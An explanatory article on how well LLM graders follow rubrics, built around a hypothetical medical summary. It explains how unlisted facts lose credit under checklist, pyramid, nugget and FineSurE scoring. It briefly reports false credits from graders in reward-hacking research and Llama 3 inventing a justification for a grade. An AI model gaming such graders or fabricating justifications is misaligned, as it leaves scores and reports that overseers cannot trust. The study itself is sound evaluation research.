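# Rubric adherence in LLM graders: stated criteria, unlisted facts and human expert ratings

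## Rubrics, model graders and the rating of summaries

A rubric is a written set of marking criteria, with points or levels for each. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and exam answers. In recent years, researchers, companies and universities have also begun using rubrics to score texts with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM grader is a language model prompted to score a text; other names in research papers include judge, rater, verifier and autograder. Rubric adherence is the degree to which the score depends only on the stated criteria.

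Suppose a medical student reads the record of Mr Miller, a 62-year-old man with chest pain, and writes a short summary. The teacher's rubric gives one point for each of five facts: his age and sex, his cardiovascular risk factors, the sudden pressure behind his breastbone, its spread to his left arm, and his sweating. The student leaves out only the sweating, but adds that the pain eases when Mr Miller rests. This is true and important, since chest pain that eases with rest is a classic sign of a heart short of blood, though the rubric doesn't mention it. A language model with the rubric in its prompt marks four criteria as met and returns 4 out of 5. A cardiologist reads the same summary, decides that the student has understood the patient, and gives it 5. Mr Miller comes from a sample sentence in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*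 (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026); the rubric and the two marks are hypothetical.

The sweating is a listed fact, meaning that the rubric names it as earning credit. The relief at rest is an unlisted fact, meaning that it is correct and relevant but not in any criterion.

### Kinds of rubric

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a rubric as a scoring instrument made up of criteria, which specify what the grader evaluates, and descriptions of performance levels. Rubrics that fit this definition can differ widely, and those differences matter for unlisted facts.

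Mr Miller's rubric is a checklist of facts, each of which the answer either contains or lacks. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this form atomic because the grader decides only whether an item is present, not how good it is. Some checklists allow for approximate or partial matches. The grading prompt in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) allows four verdicts on each item: meets, partially meets, missing and contradicts. If the item is an engine displacement of 269 cubic inches, an answer of 268.5 meets it and an answer of 340 contradicts it. If the item is a doctorate on British and American naval history, "PhD in History" partially meets it.

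Criteria with levels measure how much a response achieves or how well. In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues work through a school science question about which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. A response scores 3 for a valid conclusion and two improvements, 2 for a conclusion with one improvement or for two improvements alone, 1 for just one of these elements, and 0 for little or no correct information. The levels do not name the improvements, so a student can earn credit for one the teacher never considered, provided the grader accepts it as an improvement. However, graders can disagree about what counts. In the worked example, the student proposes stating what kind of plastic each sample was and how much weight goes on each clamp. The model records only the weight as an improvement and returns a 2. A grader who counted both would return a 3, and the level descriptions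 do not establish which score is correct.

A holistic scale asks the grader for one overall judgment that is not built up from separate criteria. A prompt in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes close, though it covers only a summary's choice of content. It asks for a rating from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the summary captures all the important content without redundancy, 3 that it has the key content along with some irrelevant details, and 1 that it is mostly irrelevant or redundant. The rating depends on what counts as "important", which the scale leaves to the grader. Chen and colleagues treat holistic scales more as a forerunner of rubrics than as rubrics proper, which seems fair because such scales give a grader very little to adhere to.

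Real instruments often mix the forms. Stadler and colleagues gave their models an instrument with six criteria. Two are yes-or-no questions about whether the facts are accurate and whether the summary identifies the patient. Three are scored from 0 to 2, for using precise clinical descriptors such as "acute" or "substernal", turning raw findings into higher-order concepts, and narrowing down the possible diagnoses. The sixth is an openly subjective global score, also from 0 to 2. Mr Miller's relief at rest could help the student on the diagnostic criterion and the global score, although it is not listed in any criterion.

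### What the grader receives and returns

A full grading prompt contains the writer's task, the source text, the rubric, the answer, and instructions for scoring. Many graders receive only some of this, or receive it in pieces. Autorubric, an open-source toolkit built by Rao and Callison-Burch, sends the model each criterion in a separate call so that one verdict does not influence the next. Its base prompt for yes-or-no criteria tells the model to judge the criterion independently of the answer's overall quality and to reply with "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", plus one or two sentences that cite the text. Ordinary code then combines the verdicts into a score. The model may well notice a relevant fact that the rubric does not list, but its reply has no field for crediting it.

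AutoSCORE instead splits grading between two model calls. The first fills in a structured record of what the response contains, including whether there is a valid conclusion, which improvements the student proposes and how many. The second takes the record, the response and the rubric and returns a whole-number score. Other graders also receive an expert-written reference answer. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, points out that a single reference fixes one path to the solution, so replacing the list of criteria with a reference answer does not remove the difficulty.

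The instructions also govern how literally the grader reads a criterion. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) tells the grader to score concepts rather than exact terms, so "SA/V ratio" satisfies a criterion about the surface-area-to-volume ratio, but it forbids credit if the grader would have to fill a gap. Autorubric's prompt is looser and lets context, tone or logical implication satisfy a criterion. Both instructions concern facts that the rubric lists and the student expresses differently. A grader can be very generous about paraphrase and still give the student nothing for an unlisted fact, such as the relief at rest, though the two kinds of generosity are easy to confuse.

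Prompts also differ in whether they include scored examples. Zero-shot prompts give the model only the rubric and instructions, while few-shot prompts add scored examples. Stadler and colleagues used three student summaries with their expert scores, two in English and one in German, and chose them to show every level of the scales. Such examples can contain information that the rubric lacks. If an expert gave credit for an unlisted fact in one of them, the model can do the same when it grades.

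Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason in steps before it gives a score. The simplest version adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Stadler and colleagues combined it with few-shot prompting by explaining, step by step, why each example had earned its scores. They also told the models to return only scores, so in their study the term covers the cue and the worked explanations, and the models produced no written reasoning to check. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that when a grader does return an explanation, it is a rationalisation after the fact. Such an explanation helps a human reviewer spot a bad verdict but is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

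### Why summaries are a hard case

A summary has limited space, so including one fact usually means leaving out another, and an omission is not necessarily a fault. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, based an evaluation method on the idea that a set of documents has no single best summary. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes the method at length.

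Annotators take several human summaries of the same material, break them into small units of meaning, and count how many writers included each unit. In the paper's example, six people summarise a case of industrial espionage. All six report that the executive José Ignacio López left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three give the date, March 1993, so that unit has a weight of 3. The units form a pyramid when sorted by weight, with a few at the top that every writer included and a very large number at the bottom that only one writer included.

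A small pyramid might have two units in the top tier and four in the next. If a summary has room for only four units, the best one includes both top units and any two of the four below. There are six ways to choose those two, so six different summaries are equally good. If a teacher turns one of them into a checklist of four facts, four of the other five summaries will score 3 out of 4 and one will score 2 out of 4, even though all six have the same pyramid score.

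The teacher could list all six units and accept any good selection, but that only helps with the alternatives the teacher has thought of. The wide base of the pyramid suggests that the next competent writer will probably include something that none of the earlier ones did. *References Matter* (2025) raises the same worry about older automatic metrics, which compare a summary with a human-written reference, because the score may change when the reference is replaced with another person's equally plausible one.

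### Three questions behind one disagreement

The model gives the student a 4, and the cardiologist gives a 5. Whether the model made a mistake is three separate questions, which have different answers here.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) uses a standard called rubric faithfulness, under which each score should be traceable to explicit criteria. Researchers check whether a grader applied the criteria correctly by comparing its marks with a human reference, which is either one expert's rating or the agreed rating of several. A false rejection occurs when the grader marks a criterion unmet but the reference marks it met, for instance because the grader fails to recognise "clammy and drenched" as sweating. A false credit is the opposite error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes false credits in which the grader accepts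 one part of a two-part criterion or infers a required claim that the answer never makes. The model that scored Mr Miller's summary made neither kind of error, because the summary does omit the sweating.

Some grading errors come from the rubric rather than the grader. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes among its types of rubric defect missing criteria and criteria so narrow that they predictably penalise good answers. A grader that follows an incomplete rubric more closely only reproduces its gaps more reliably. Rao and Callison-Burch concede that their toolkit assumes a well-designed rubric. Human graders can revise the rubric when unexpected answers turn up, and in some settings they have to accommodate such answers. Nagl explains that German examination law forbids an examiner to mark as wrong a solution that is defensible and consistently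 argued. Under a rubric, however, such a solution gets credit only if the rubric lists it or the grader departs from the rubric.

Human reference scores sometimes follow the listed criteria by design. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, three doctors gave each medical student's response 0, 0.5 or 1 according to guidelines from the teacher who wrote the question, and the majority score became the reference. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) used a looser rubric in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*. Their specialists deducted points for flaws in general categories such as "missing important concepts", so each specialist had to judge what was important. They also rated each summary's usefulness and could comment on anything that did not fit the rubric. A model could apply a fixed list of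 facts perfectly and still disagree with such ratings.

A grader can also match the human expert's choice when the rubric does not support it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) considers rubrics that set out several criteria, such as safety and concision, without a rule for trading one against the other. If one answer is safer and the other is shorter, such a rubric supports neither choice. Neither a match nor a mismatch with the expert proves whether a grader followed the rubric, so an agreement statistic alone is not enough to establish adherence.

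Whether the 4 or the 5 is the better mark depends on how one defines a grade. Nagl contrasts the view in language-processing research, where an automatic grader is a predictor of the human grade, with the view in examination law, where a grade is the application of a stated standard, with reasons, to an answer that may legitimately differ from the reference. On the first view, the 4 is an error. On the second, the cardiologist should explain the fifth point, and the teacher may owe the student a better rubric.

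### Where these graders work

One major use of rubrics is in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. ResearcherBench, which Rao and Callison-Burch use to try out their toolkit, has 65 questions about AI research and 931 weighted yes-or-no criteria. A system that tends to select different facts from those in the criteria can rank lower on such a benchmark without being less informative. *PReMISE* (2026) makes the general point that changing the rubric changes the measurement even when the grading model stays the same.

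In education, grading errors affect the person being assessed. Wang and colleagues note that large examinations such as the TOEFL and the GRE already use automated scoring (not necessarily by language models) alongside human raters. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and the main duties for providers and users are due to apply from December 2027.

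In clinical training, what a student learns from a score often matters more than the score itself. Stadler and colleagues want to use model graders with virtual patients, which are computer simulations that medical students use to practise diagnosis. These simulations seldom give individual feedback on a student's summary. A student who loses a point for the sweating but gets no feedback on the relief at rest may conclude that the relief was not worth mentioning.

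Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. Grading errors then affect more than the answers in which they occur, because training shifts the model towards whatever scores well. If unlisted facts never earn points, training does not encourage the model to include them, even when they would be useful to a reader.

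## How a score is computed and where unlisted facts drop out

To score a summary against a checklist, a grader splits the text into small units of content and matches them to the criteria. It then adds up the weights of the matches and normalises the total, usually by dividing it by the highest possible total. A language model often does the splitting and matching in a single reply, and ordinary code then does the arithmetic.

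In the summary of Mr Miller, the split produces "the pain eases when he rests" as one unit. This unit matches no criterion, and only matches are weighted and added, so it contributes nothing to the total. It can still lower the final score if the divisor increases with the number of units in the summary.

Some current grading prompts start from the list of expected facts without first splitting the answer into units. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for AI search systems, the grading model receives such a list and labels each fact as fully covered, partly covered or not covered by the answer. The prompt instructs the model to judge strictly and reply with only these labels. The relief at rest therefore never becomes a unit, and readers of the output can't tell that the answer contained it. A grader that goes through the answer sentence by sentence at least leaves a record of what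 matched nothing on the list, which a teacher can inspect.

### The fixed-list score

Suppose criterion *i* is worth *wᵢ* points, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the grader marks it met and 0 if not. The fixed-list score is then

(*w₁m₁* + *w₂m₂* + … + *wₙmₙ*) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*)

If each criterion is worth one point, the score is the number of criteria met divided by the number listed. Developers who train models on rubric scores use a similar weighted sum as the reward.

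A fixed list is exactly right for some tasks. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* gives the example of extracting all the email addresses from a text, where the rubric lists every address and gives a point for each one extracted correctly. The text contains a fixed number of addresses, so a careful list won't miss any correct answer. There is no such complete list of the facts in a patient's record that are worth putting in a summary.

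Suppose the teacher expands Mr Miller's rubric to eight facts worth one point each. Summary A contains five of them and nothing else. Summary B contains four, plus three correct and relevant facts that the rubric omits: the pain eases at rest, it began on the stairs, and he had a milder attack the week before. The fixed-list score is 5/8 for A and 4/8 for B. If the teacher allows half a point for each unlisted fact, B rises to 5.5/8 and overtakes A. Any credit above a third of a point per unlisted fact would put B ahead, because B has three of them and trails by one point.

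The order of the two summaries therefore depends on how many points the relief at rest should get. The rubric doesn't include that number, and the teacher, who has set a value for the sweating, has never had to choose one for the relief.

The fixed-list score is a form of recall, the share of the list that the summary contains. Evaluators who want to discourage padding often add precision, the share of the summary's facts that are on the list, which is 5/5 for A and 4/7 for B. They usually combine the two using the harmonic mean, known as F1, which is 0.77 for A and 0.53 for B. This widens the gap between A and B from 0.13 to 0.24. B's three extra facts have no effect on recall, but they lower its F1 even though all of them are true and useful.

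### The pyramid method

Unlisted facts caused problems in human grading long before language models were used as graders. In the early Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation contests that the US standards institute NIST began in 2001, evaluators compared each system's summary with a single human-written one. Nenkova and colleagues recount that the evaluators also scored whether sentences that matched nothing in the human summary contained important information. However, the organisers eventually adopted the average coverage of the human summary's units as their metric, which leaves those extra scores out. Marcu reported in 2001 that some systems lost too much credit because they included content that ranked as highly relevant to the topic but was missing from the human summary.

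The pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses several human summaries instead. A unit's weight is the number of these reference summaries that contain it, so a unit found in none of them has a weight of zero. To score a new summary, annotators add up the weights of its units and divide by the total for an ideal summary, which takes the highest-weighted units first. The method's two main versions differ in how long the ideal summary is.

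Suppose five reference summaries yield ten units, with weights of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A new summary contains units with weights of 4, 4, 3 and 2, plus two units that none of the references has, so its total weight is 13. The original version divides this total by that of an ideal summary with the same number of units, here six. The six heaviest units add up to 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 19, so the score is 13/19, or 0.68. If the writer deletes the two unlisted units, the ideal summary shrinks to four units with a total of 14, and the score rises to 13/14, or 0.93.

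Two correct additions thus lower the score by 0.24. The method penalizes them because a summary has limited room, and the writer could have used those two places for units with weights of 3 and 2. This is a reasonable measure of the loss when the length limit is tight. But a weight of zero means only that five particular people left the unit out, which is weak evidence that a reader would not want it.

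The later version, which Nenkova and colleagues call the modified score, gives the ideal summary as many units as the average reference. A unit's weight is the number of references that contain it. The ten weights add up to 25, so the five references have an average of five units each. The five heaviest units have a total weight of 17, so the new summary scores 13/17, or 0.76, with or without its two unlisted units.

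Nenkova and colleagues compared both versions with two NIST assessors' overall ratings of how well each summary responded to its topic, using 25 automatic systems and 20 sets of documents from the 2005 contest. The modified score correlated with the ratings at 0.81 and 0.90, and the original score at 0.77 and 0.86. Ignoring unlisted content therefore matched human judgement slightly better than penalising it. The penalty may not fully explain the difference, because the original score requires annotators to count the units outside the pyramid, and many said they were unsure how to annotate that content. Neither version gives positive credit for unlisted content, so the comparison doesn't show whether doing so would match the ratings even better.

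Adding references turns some unlisted units into listed ones. When Nenkova and colleagues used one reference, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who had written the reference. In about 8% of comparisons between summaries of clearly different quality, the worse one scored higher. This almost never happened with four references, and Nenkova and colleagues recommend using four or five. *References Matter* measured the same weakness in older metrics by scoring human-written news summaries against one another with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. The scores for a single article spanned about 35 points on average, compared with fewer than 20 for the outputs of different summarisation systems.

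However, scores can be stable even when the list is incomplete. Nenkova and colleagues cite a study by van Halteren and Teufel, who collected 50 summaries of a single text and found that new content kept appearing as they added summaries.

### FineSurE and the cost of an extra sentence

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to match a summary's numbered sentences to a list of key facts, which are short statements of a single point. The model marks each key fact as supported by the summary or not, and lists the numbers of the relevant sentences. Code then computes completeness, the percentage of key facts marked as supported, and conciseness, the percentage of sentences tied to at least one key fact. A separate prompt checks the sentences for factual errors, and the faithfulness score is the share of sentences without errors.

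In their illustration, a three-sentence summary of a newspaper article about cheap holidays in Bulgaria covers three of four key facts, so its completeness is 75%. Two of its three sentences relate to a key fact, so its conciseness is 66%. Only one sentence is factually correct, so its faithfulness is 33%.

A correct but unlisted fact lowers conciseness only when its sentence contains no key fact. Suppose a student describes Mr Miller in four correct sentences, each tied to a key fact, and adds a fifth: "The pain eases when he rests." Completeness doesn't change, faithfulness stays at 100%, and conciseness falls from 100% to 80%. If the student instead joins the same words to an existing sentence with "and", conciseness stays at 100%.

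Song and colleagues intended conciseness to work roughly this way, since they define it as leaving out information beyond the key facts. This definition makes sense when the key facts include everything worth saying. By default, people write the list, and they know what matters in fields such as medicine. When no human list is available, a model extracts up to 16 key facts from a reference summary, so the score again depends on what one person chose to include.

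With GPT-4-turbo as the grader, FineSurE's scores for news summaries correlated with human scores at 0.69 for completeness and 0.51 for conciseness. When a model also wrote the key facts, the correlations fell to 0.57 and 0.44. Song and colleagues calculated the human scores by applying the same formulas to people's annotations, so a good correlation means that the model matched key facts to the text much as people did, not that readers would have minded the sentences that matched no key fact.

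### Nuggets

Researchers who evaluate search systems use "nugget" to mean much the same thing as a key fact. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) traces the term to Voorhees, who introduced it in 2003 for judging answers to questions. Assessors label a nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is worth having but not essential. Lin and Demner-Fushman later combined several assessors' labels into finer grades of importance, similar to the weighting in a pyramid.

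Researchers have revived the method to test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents it has looked up. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the whole process with GPT-4o. The model reads the relevant passages and keeps updating a list of at most 30 nuggets. It then labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important. Finally, the model decides whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the fraction of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

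A fact that the model has extracted may therefore still not count, because it falls outside the top 20, the model labels it only "okay", or the answer expresses only part of it. Pradeep and colleagues show five sample nuggets for a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. One answer fully supports two of them, partly supports two and omits the fifth. If these five were the whole list, the answer would score 2/4 on the main measure, which excludes the one "okay" nugget, and 2/5 on a measure that counted all five. The partly supported nuggets add nothing to either score.

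The list also depends on who writes it. One automatic sample for the same question includes the point that rulers encouraged European traders to come to their ports, while the sample edited by human assessors instead includes the lasting harm to Africa. Pradeep and colleagues consider the lists quite similar overall, but their results suggest that such differences matter for individual questions. On 36 questions with human-edited nuggets, the fully automatic method ranked competing systems much as the human assessors did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Within single questions, agreement averaged only 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o used the assessors' own list and only did the matching, so part of the disagreement came from the choice of facts. A fixed list can therefore be good enough to compare systems over many questions but still be a poor basis for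 marking one answer.

This kind of score measures only recall, so an unlisted fact carries no direct penalty. However, it still counts toward the 400-word limit on answers in that evaluation.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare count of how many report sentences mention no listed fact. The track was a contest in which systems wrote reports from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Human assessors compared 24,399 sentences from the reports with the listed facts, called nuggets, for each topic, and 14,914 of the sentences (61%) mentioned none. So at most 61% of the sentences held only unlisted facts, and the true share is surely lower, because some of those sentences will have been introductions, repetition or mistakes.

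The lists in that contest were deliberately short. In a trial round, language models turned the passages that assessors had highlighted into an average of 146 nugget questions per topic. In the main round, assessors decided which broad questions a good report should answer and kept only the facts that addressed them, which left 16. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different topics, but it shows how much useful material a sensible author may leave off a list.

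Lawrie and colleagues also use a more lenient form of precision called "sentence support", which is the share of a report's sentences that the cited documents fully support, whether or not those sentences contain a nugget. People made most of these judgements, and GPT-5 Mini filled in about a third that were missing because of a technical error. The final score is the F1 of sentence support and nugget coverage. If summaries A and B put each fact in its own fully supported sentence, both have perfect support, and their scores are 0.77 and 0.67. The gap is 0.10, compared with 0.24 when precision counted only listed facts. B still gets no credit for its extra facts, but it no longer loses points for including them. Extra facts can still lower a score by making a report longer, because the organisers cut each report off at its character limit before scoring, and most systems wrote past the limit.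 An unlisted fact near the start can push a listed one past the cutoff.

Other recent work keeps the list and refines what goes on it. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) uses vital and okay nuggets as the rubric for checking answers from models that search the web. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) sorts nuggets into "must have", "should have" and "avoid", which covers wrong, off-topic or otherwise undesirable information. A teacher can penalise padding by listing it under "avoid", but a fact on none of the lists does not lower the score. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes an evaluation that assesses completeness as well as factual grounding, which does not depend on whether anyone listed the fact.

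### Leaving room for unlisted content

A rubric's author can also make the criteria less restrictive by writing them as questions. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that a question-and-answer nugget separates what the reader needs to know from the content that satisfies the need, so one question can have several valid answers. For example, "What makes the pain better or worse?" covers the relief at rest, which "the pain gets worse on exertion" leaves out. The benefit shrinks if the grader accepts only the answers that the rubric's author supplied.

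In *TREMA-UNH at TREC*, Farzi and Dietz gave the grader no listed answers at all. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) wrote ten open questions for each search query, and a second model graded how well a passage answered each question, from 0 to 5. For a query about whether sexual assault is a social injustice, one passage was a single sentence restating the query as a fact. Llama 3 8B gave it the top grade on five of the ten questions. To justify one of these grades, the model described a discussion of power and privilege that the passage did not contain. In a second run it gave only one top grade, on the same question and with an equally false explanation. An older model, FLAN-T5-large, gave no grade above 2. Farzi and Dietz advised against using that version of Llama 3 as a grader. Both grading models are small and long outdated, so little can be inferred from their error rates about current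 graders, but any grader without a listed answer still has less to check its verdict against.

Three other designs keep a fixed list and add a criterion for "other valid points", a bonus (usually capped) for each unlisted fact, or a holistic criterion for the quality of the content. The table applies versions of the first two to summaries A and B, assuming the grader accepts all three of B's unlisted facts.

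| Scoring rule | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight listed facts only | 5/8 (63%) | 4/8 (50%) |
| Half a point per unlisted fact, no cap | 5/8 (63%) | 5.5/8 (69%) |
| Half a point per unlisted fact, capped at one point | 5/8 (63%) | 5/8 (63%) |
| "Other valid points" criterion worth one point | 5/9 (56%) | 5/9 (56%) |
| "Other valid points" criterion worth two points | 5/10 (50%) | 6/10 (60%) |

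The table shows only how each design calculates a score. None of the works in this section compares these designs on the same summaries with expert marks. Whether graders follow an instruction to count or ignore unlisted facts is a separate experimental question.

With an "other valid points" criterion, the grader has to decide what is valid. It may credit a true but trivial detail, such as the colour of Mr Miller's shirt, or reward a listed fact twice because the student repeated it in other words. It may also accept a plausible claim that the record does not support. The grading prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) has safeguards against all of these. It instructs the model to judge only the supplied criteria, though some of these are broad principles. Additional content can raise the score on a principle only if it is correct, relevant, non-redundant and suitable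 in scope, and materially helps to fulfil the criterion. The prompt also warns against assuming that plausible claims are correct and against penalising a sufficient answer for being short. This is a sensible compromise, since unlisted facts can earn credit only by serving a purpose stated in the rubric. It also shifts much of the decision from the rubric's author to the grader, who must judge what counts as material.

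A holistic criterion is meant to reward facts that the rubric doesn't list, but a grader's other ratings may influence the holistic score. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, studied how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated news summaries on broad qualities such as coherence and relevance. When GPT-4 gave several ratings in one reply, its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.98, while the human scores correlated at only 0.32. The earlier rating had apparently influenced the later one. If the same thing happens when a grader marks eight listed facts and then gives an overall score, that score may mostly repeat the checklist, and B's extra facts will add little to it. Asking for the holistic score in a separate call should reduce this risk.

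Stureborg and colleagues found other problems that a separate call would not fix. GPT-4 favoured summaries with predictable wording more than experts did, so a holistic score may rise because of smooth prose rather than an additional fact. On a scale from 1 to 100, the models gave scores such as 90 and 95 very often and almost never went below 60. GPT-4's repeated ratings of the same summaries also agreed less with one another than different human annotators' ratings did. Holistic graders can also be too harsh. In an example from Song and colleagues, human annotators found eight of ten key facts in a summary, but a GPT-4 grader that rated completeness as a whole, without the list, gave it 2 out of 5. All of this evidence concerns broad ratings in general, and the models are several generations old.

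A capped bonus keeps more of the checklist's structure and limits the reward for padding, because extra facts add nothing to the score once the student reaches the cap. But if the bonus can add one point to the eight, a student who includes all eight listed facts and two unlisted ones would score 9/8. If the teacher cuts the score off at 8/8, an unlisted fact can help a student who missed a listed fact but not one who included all eight. Dividing by 9 avoids this, but a student who gives all eight listed facts and nothing else then gets 89%, and can reach full marks only by finding something the teacher did not think of. An "other valid points" criterion has the same effect, since its points are already part of the total.

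## When model graders withhold credit that human graders give

A student can also lose points for facts that the rubric does list. If the student writes that Mr Miller was "diaphoretic" and the grader doesn't connect this with the listed sweating, the grader will mark the criterion as unmet. The studies in this section compare models with people on listed criteria or on overall essay marks, so they measure general strictness and don't test unlisted facts. They are still indirectly relevant to unlisted facts, because a human who lets one strength make up for a weakness elsewhere can reward an unlisted fact without deciding to.

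### How a listed fact fails to earn its point

"Diaphoretic" is the medical word for sweating, and a current model is unlikely to misunderstand it. "His shirt was soaked through" is harder because the grader has to infer that the cause was sweat and not, for example, rain. A grader following the QUBRIC prompt, which accepts synonyms but forbids filling gaps, could well reject this phrase, while a cardiologist would probably give the point. The studies below do not count rejected paraphrases separately from other disagreements, so they give no rate for this error.

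Partly met criteria cause a different problem. Suppose Mr Miller smokes, has high blood pressure and lost his father to a heart attack at 50, but the student mentions only the smoking and the blood pressure. The rubric gives one point for "his cardiovascular risk factors" and doesn't say how many are enough. On a yes-or-no scale, the grader has to either give the full point or withhold it, and withholding it is a strict but defensible reading of the rubric.

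Some criteria bundle several requirements. "Sudden pressure behind his breastbone" covers the onset, quality and location of the pain, and a student who writes "pressure behind his breastbone" has given two of the three. If the criterion requires all three, "unmet" is the correct verdict, and the problem is that the teacher put them in one criterion. Bundling can lower scores a lot. If a student has a 90% chance of including each part, and the chances are independent, the student will earn an average of 90% of the points from three separate criteria, but about 73% from a single criterion that requires all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

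A model grader can also withhold a point for a small error in an otherwise excellent answer. The student gives Mr Miller's age as 64 instead of 62, and the model marks the criterion for age and sex unmet. The cardiologist notices the error but gives the point, because two years make no difference to the diagnosis and everything else shows that the student understood the patient. The cardiologist takes the whole summary into account when judging this criterion, which a grader cannot do if it follows Autorubric's instruction to judge each criterion independently of overall quality.

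### Research plans and seven conditions

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, compared model graders with experts on each criterion. They had trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, to write research plans and wanted to know whether its plans had improved. Each research goal came with ten criteria that other language models had extracted from a published paper. For 100 machine learning goals, three experts each checked a plan from the trained model and one from the original model against the criteria, and their majority verdict served as the human reference. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode graded the same plans.

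The models agreed with the experts on 89% to 98% of the criteria the experts marked violated, but on only 22% to 49% of those the experts marked satisfied. Of the criteria the experts marked satisfied, GPT-5 accepted the fewest, 22% for the original model's plans and 29% for the trained model's. Gemini accepted the most, 49% and 46%.

The published rates imply that the experts marked about 84 of every 100 criteria as satisfied in the trained model's plans. GPT-5 accepted about 25 of those 84 and one of the other 16, which makes 59 false rejections and one false credit. The high agreement on violations partly reflects how often GPT-5 rejected criteria, since a grader that rejected three in four at random would also agree with 75% of the experts' rejections. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.10 for GPT-5 on these plans.

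Goel and colleagues think the model probably withheld credit because it treated partial fulfilment differently from the human experts. The experts were generally lenient and marked a criterion satisfied if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

However, the experts' guidelines required them to reject a criterion if the plan had any relevant weakness. The relevant part of the plan had to meet seven conditions: address the requirement, give specific details, justify its approach, contain no overlooked flaws, avoid needless cost, raise no ethical concerns and fit with the rest of the plan. The models received much the same conditions. Their rejections count as false only because the experts disagreed with them. Judged by the written conditions, the experts may have made more mistakes than the models did.

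The seven conditions also explain how a decent plan can fail most of its criteria. If a plan has an 85% chance of meeting each condition, and the chances are again assumed to be independent, it meets all seven only 32% of the time. The chances surely aren't independent, so the real figure would be higher, but the example shows how quickly credit can fall as conditions are added. The models' prompt made grading stricter still by telling them to list the plan's weaknesses first and to be as strict as possible within reason. Goel and colleagues had found that the smaller model they used as a grader in training was too lenient when it didn't list weaknesses first. Listing them brought its verdicts closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4, but not necessarily to those of the experts, which they collected only at the end of the project.

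Some of the verdicts are published in full, including those for a research goal to design a system that automatically improves the documentation that tells language models how to use software tools. Claude judged that the original model's plan met four of the ten criteria, and GPT-5 judged that it met two. One compound criterion required the system to handle complex parameter ranges, combinations of parameters and potential sources of error. Claude noted that the plan would detect anomalies and analyse patterns of failure, but rejected the criterion because it found nothing specific about ranges and combinations.

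Another criterion required the system to work for a large number of tools. The plan proposed a distributed pipeline for hundreds of tools, and Claude did not dispute that this addressed the requirement. Claude still marked the criterion as unmet because the details were thin, the justification was weak, and constant monitoring might be expensive. An expert who gives credit for addressing a point would have marked it as met.

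GPT-5 even failed the plan on the criterion that the system be fully automated, which Claude had passed on all seven conditions. GPT-5's only objection was that the plan is inconsistent about human annotation. The plan does promise to need none, yet it relies on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. I think the objection is fair if the rubric is read literally, though a busy expert might well forgive the inconsistency.

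The three models agreed with one another moderately well on whether a plan covered what a criterion required, with kappas of 0.57 to 0.63. They agreed less on whether the plan contained overlooked flaws or was justified well enough, with kappas mostly below 0.35. Summary checklists are mainly used to check whether facts are present, so models and experts probably differ less on summaries than they did on research plans.

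### What happens to half-met criteria

With a third verdict, "partially satisfied", graders don't have to round to a pass or a fail. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* on long reports by commercial AI research systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. Their benchmark has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Nine expert annotators graded 303 reports, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same ones. A partially satisfied criterion earns half its weight on the three-way scale. Sharma and colleagues also made a two-way scale by counting every partial verdict as a failure.

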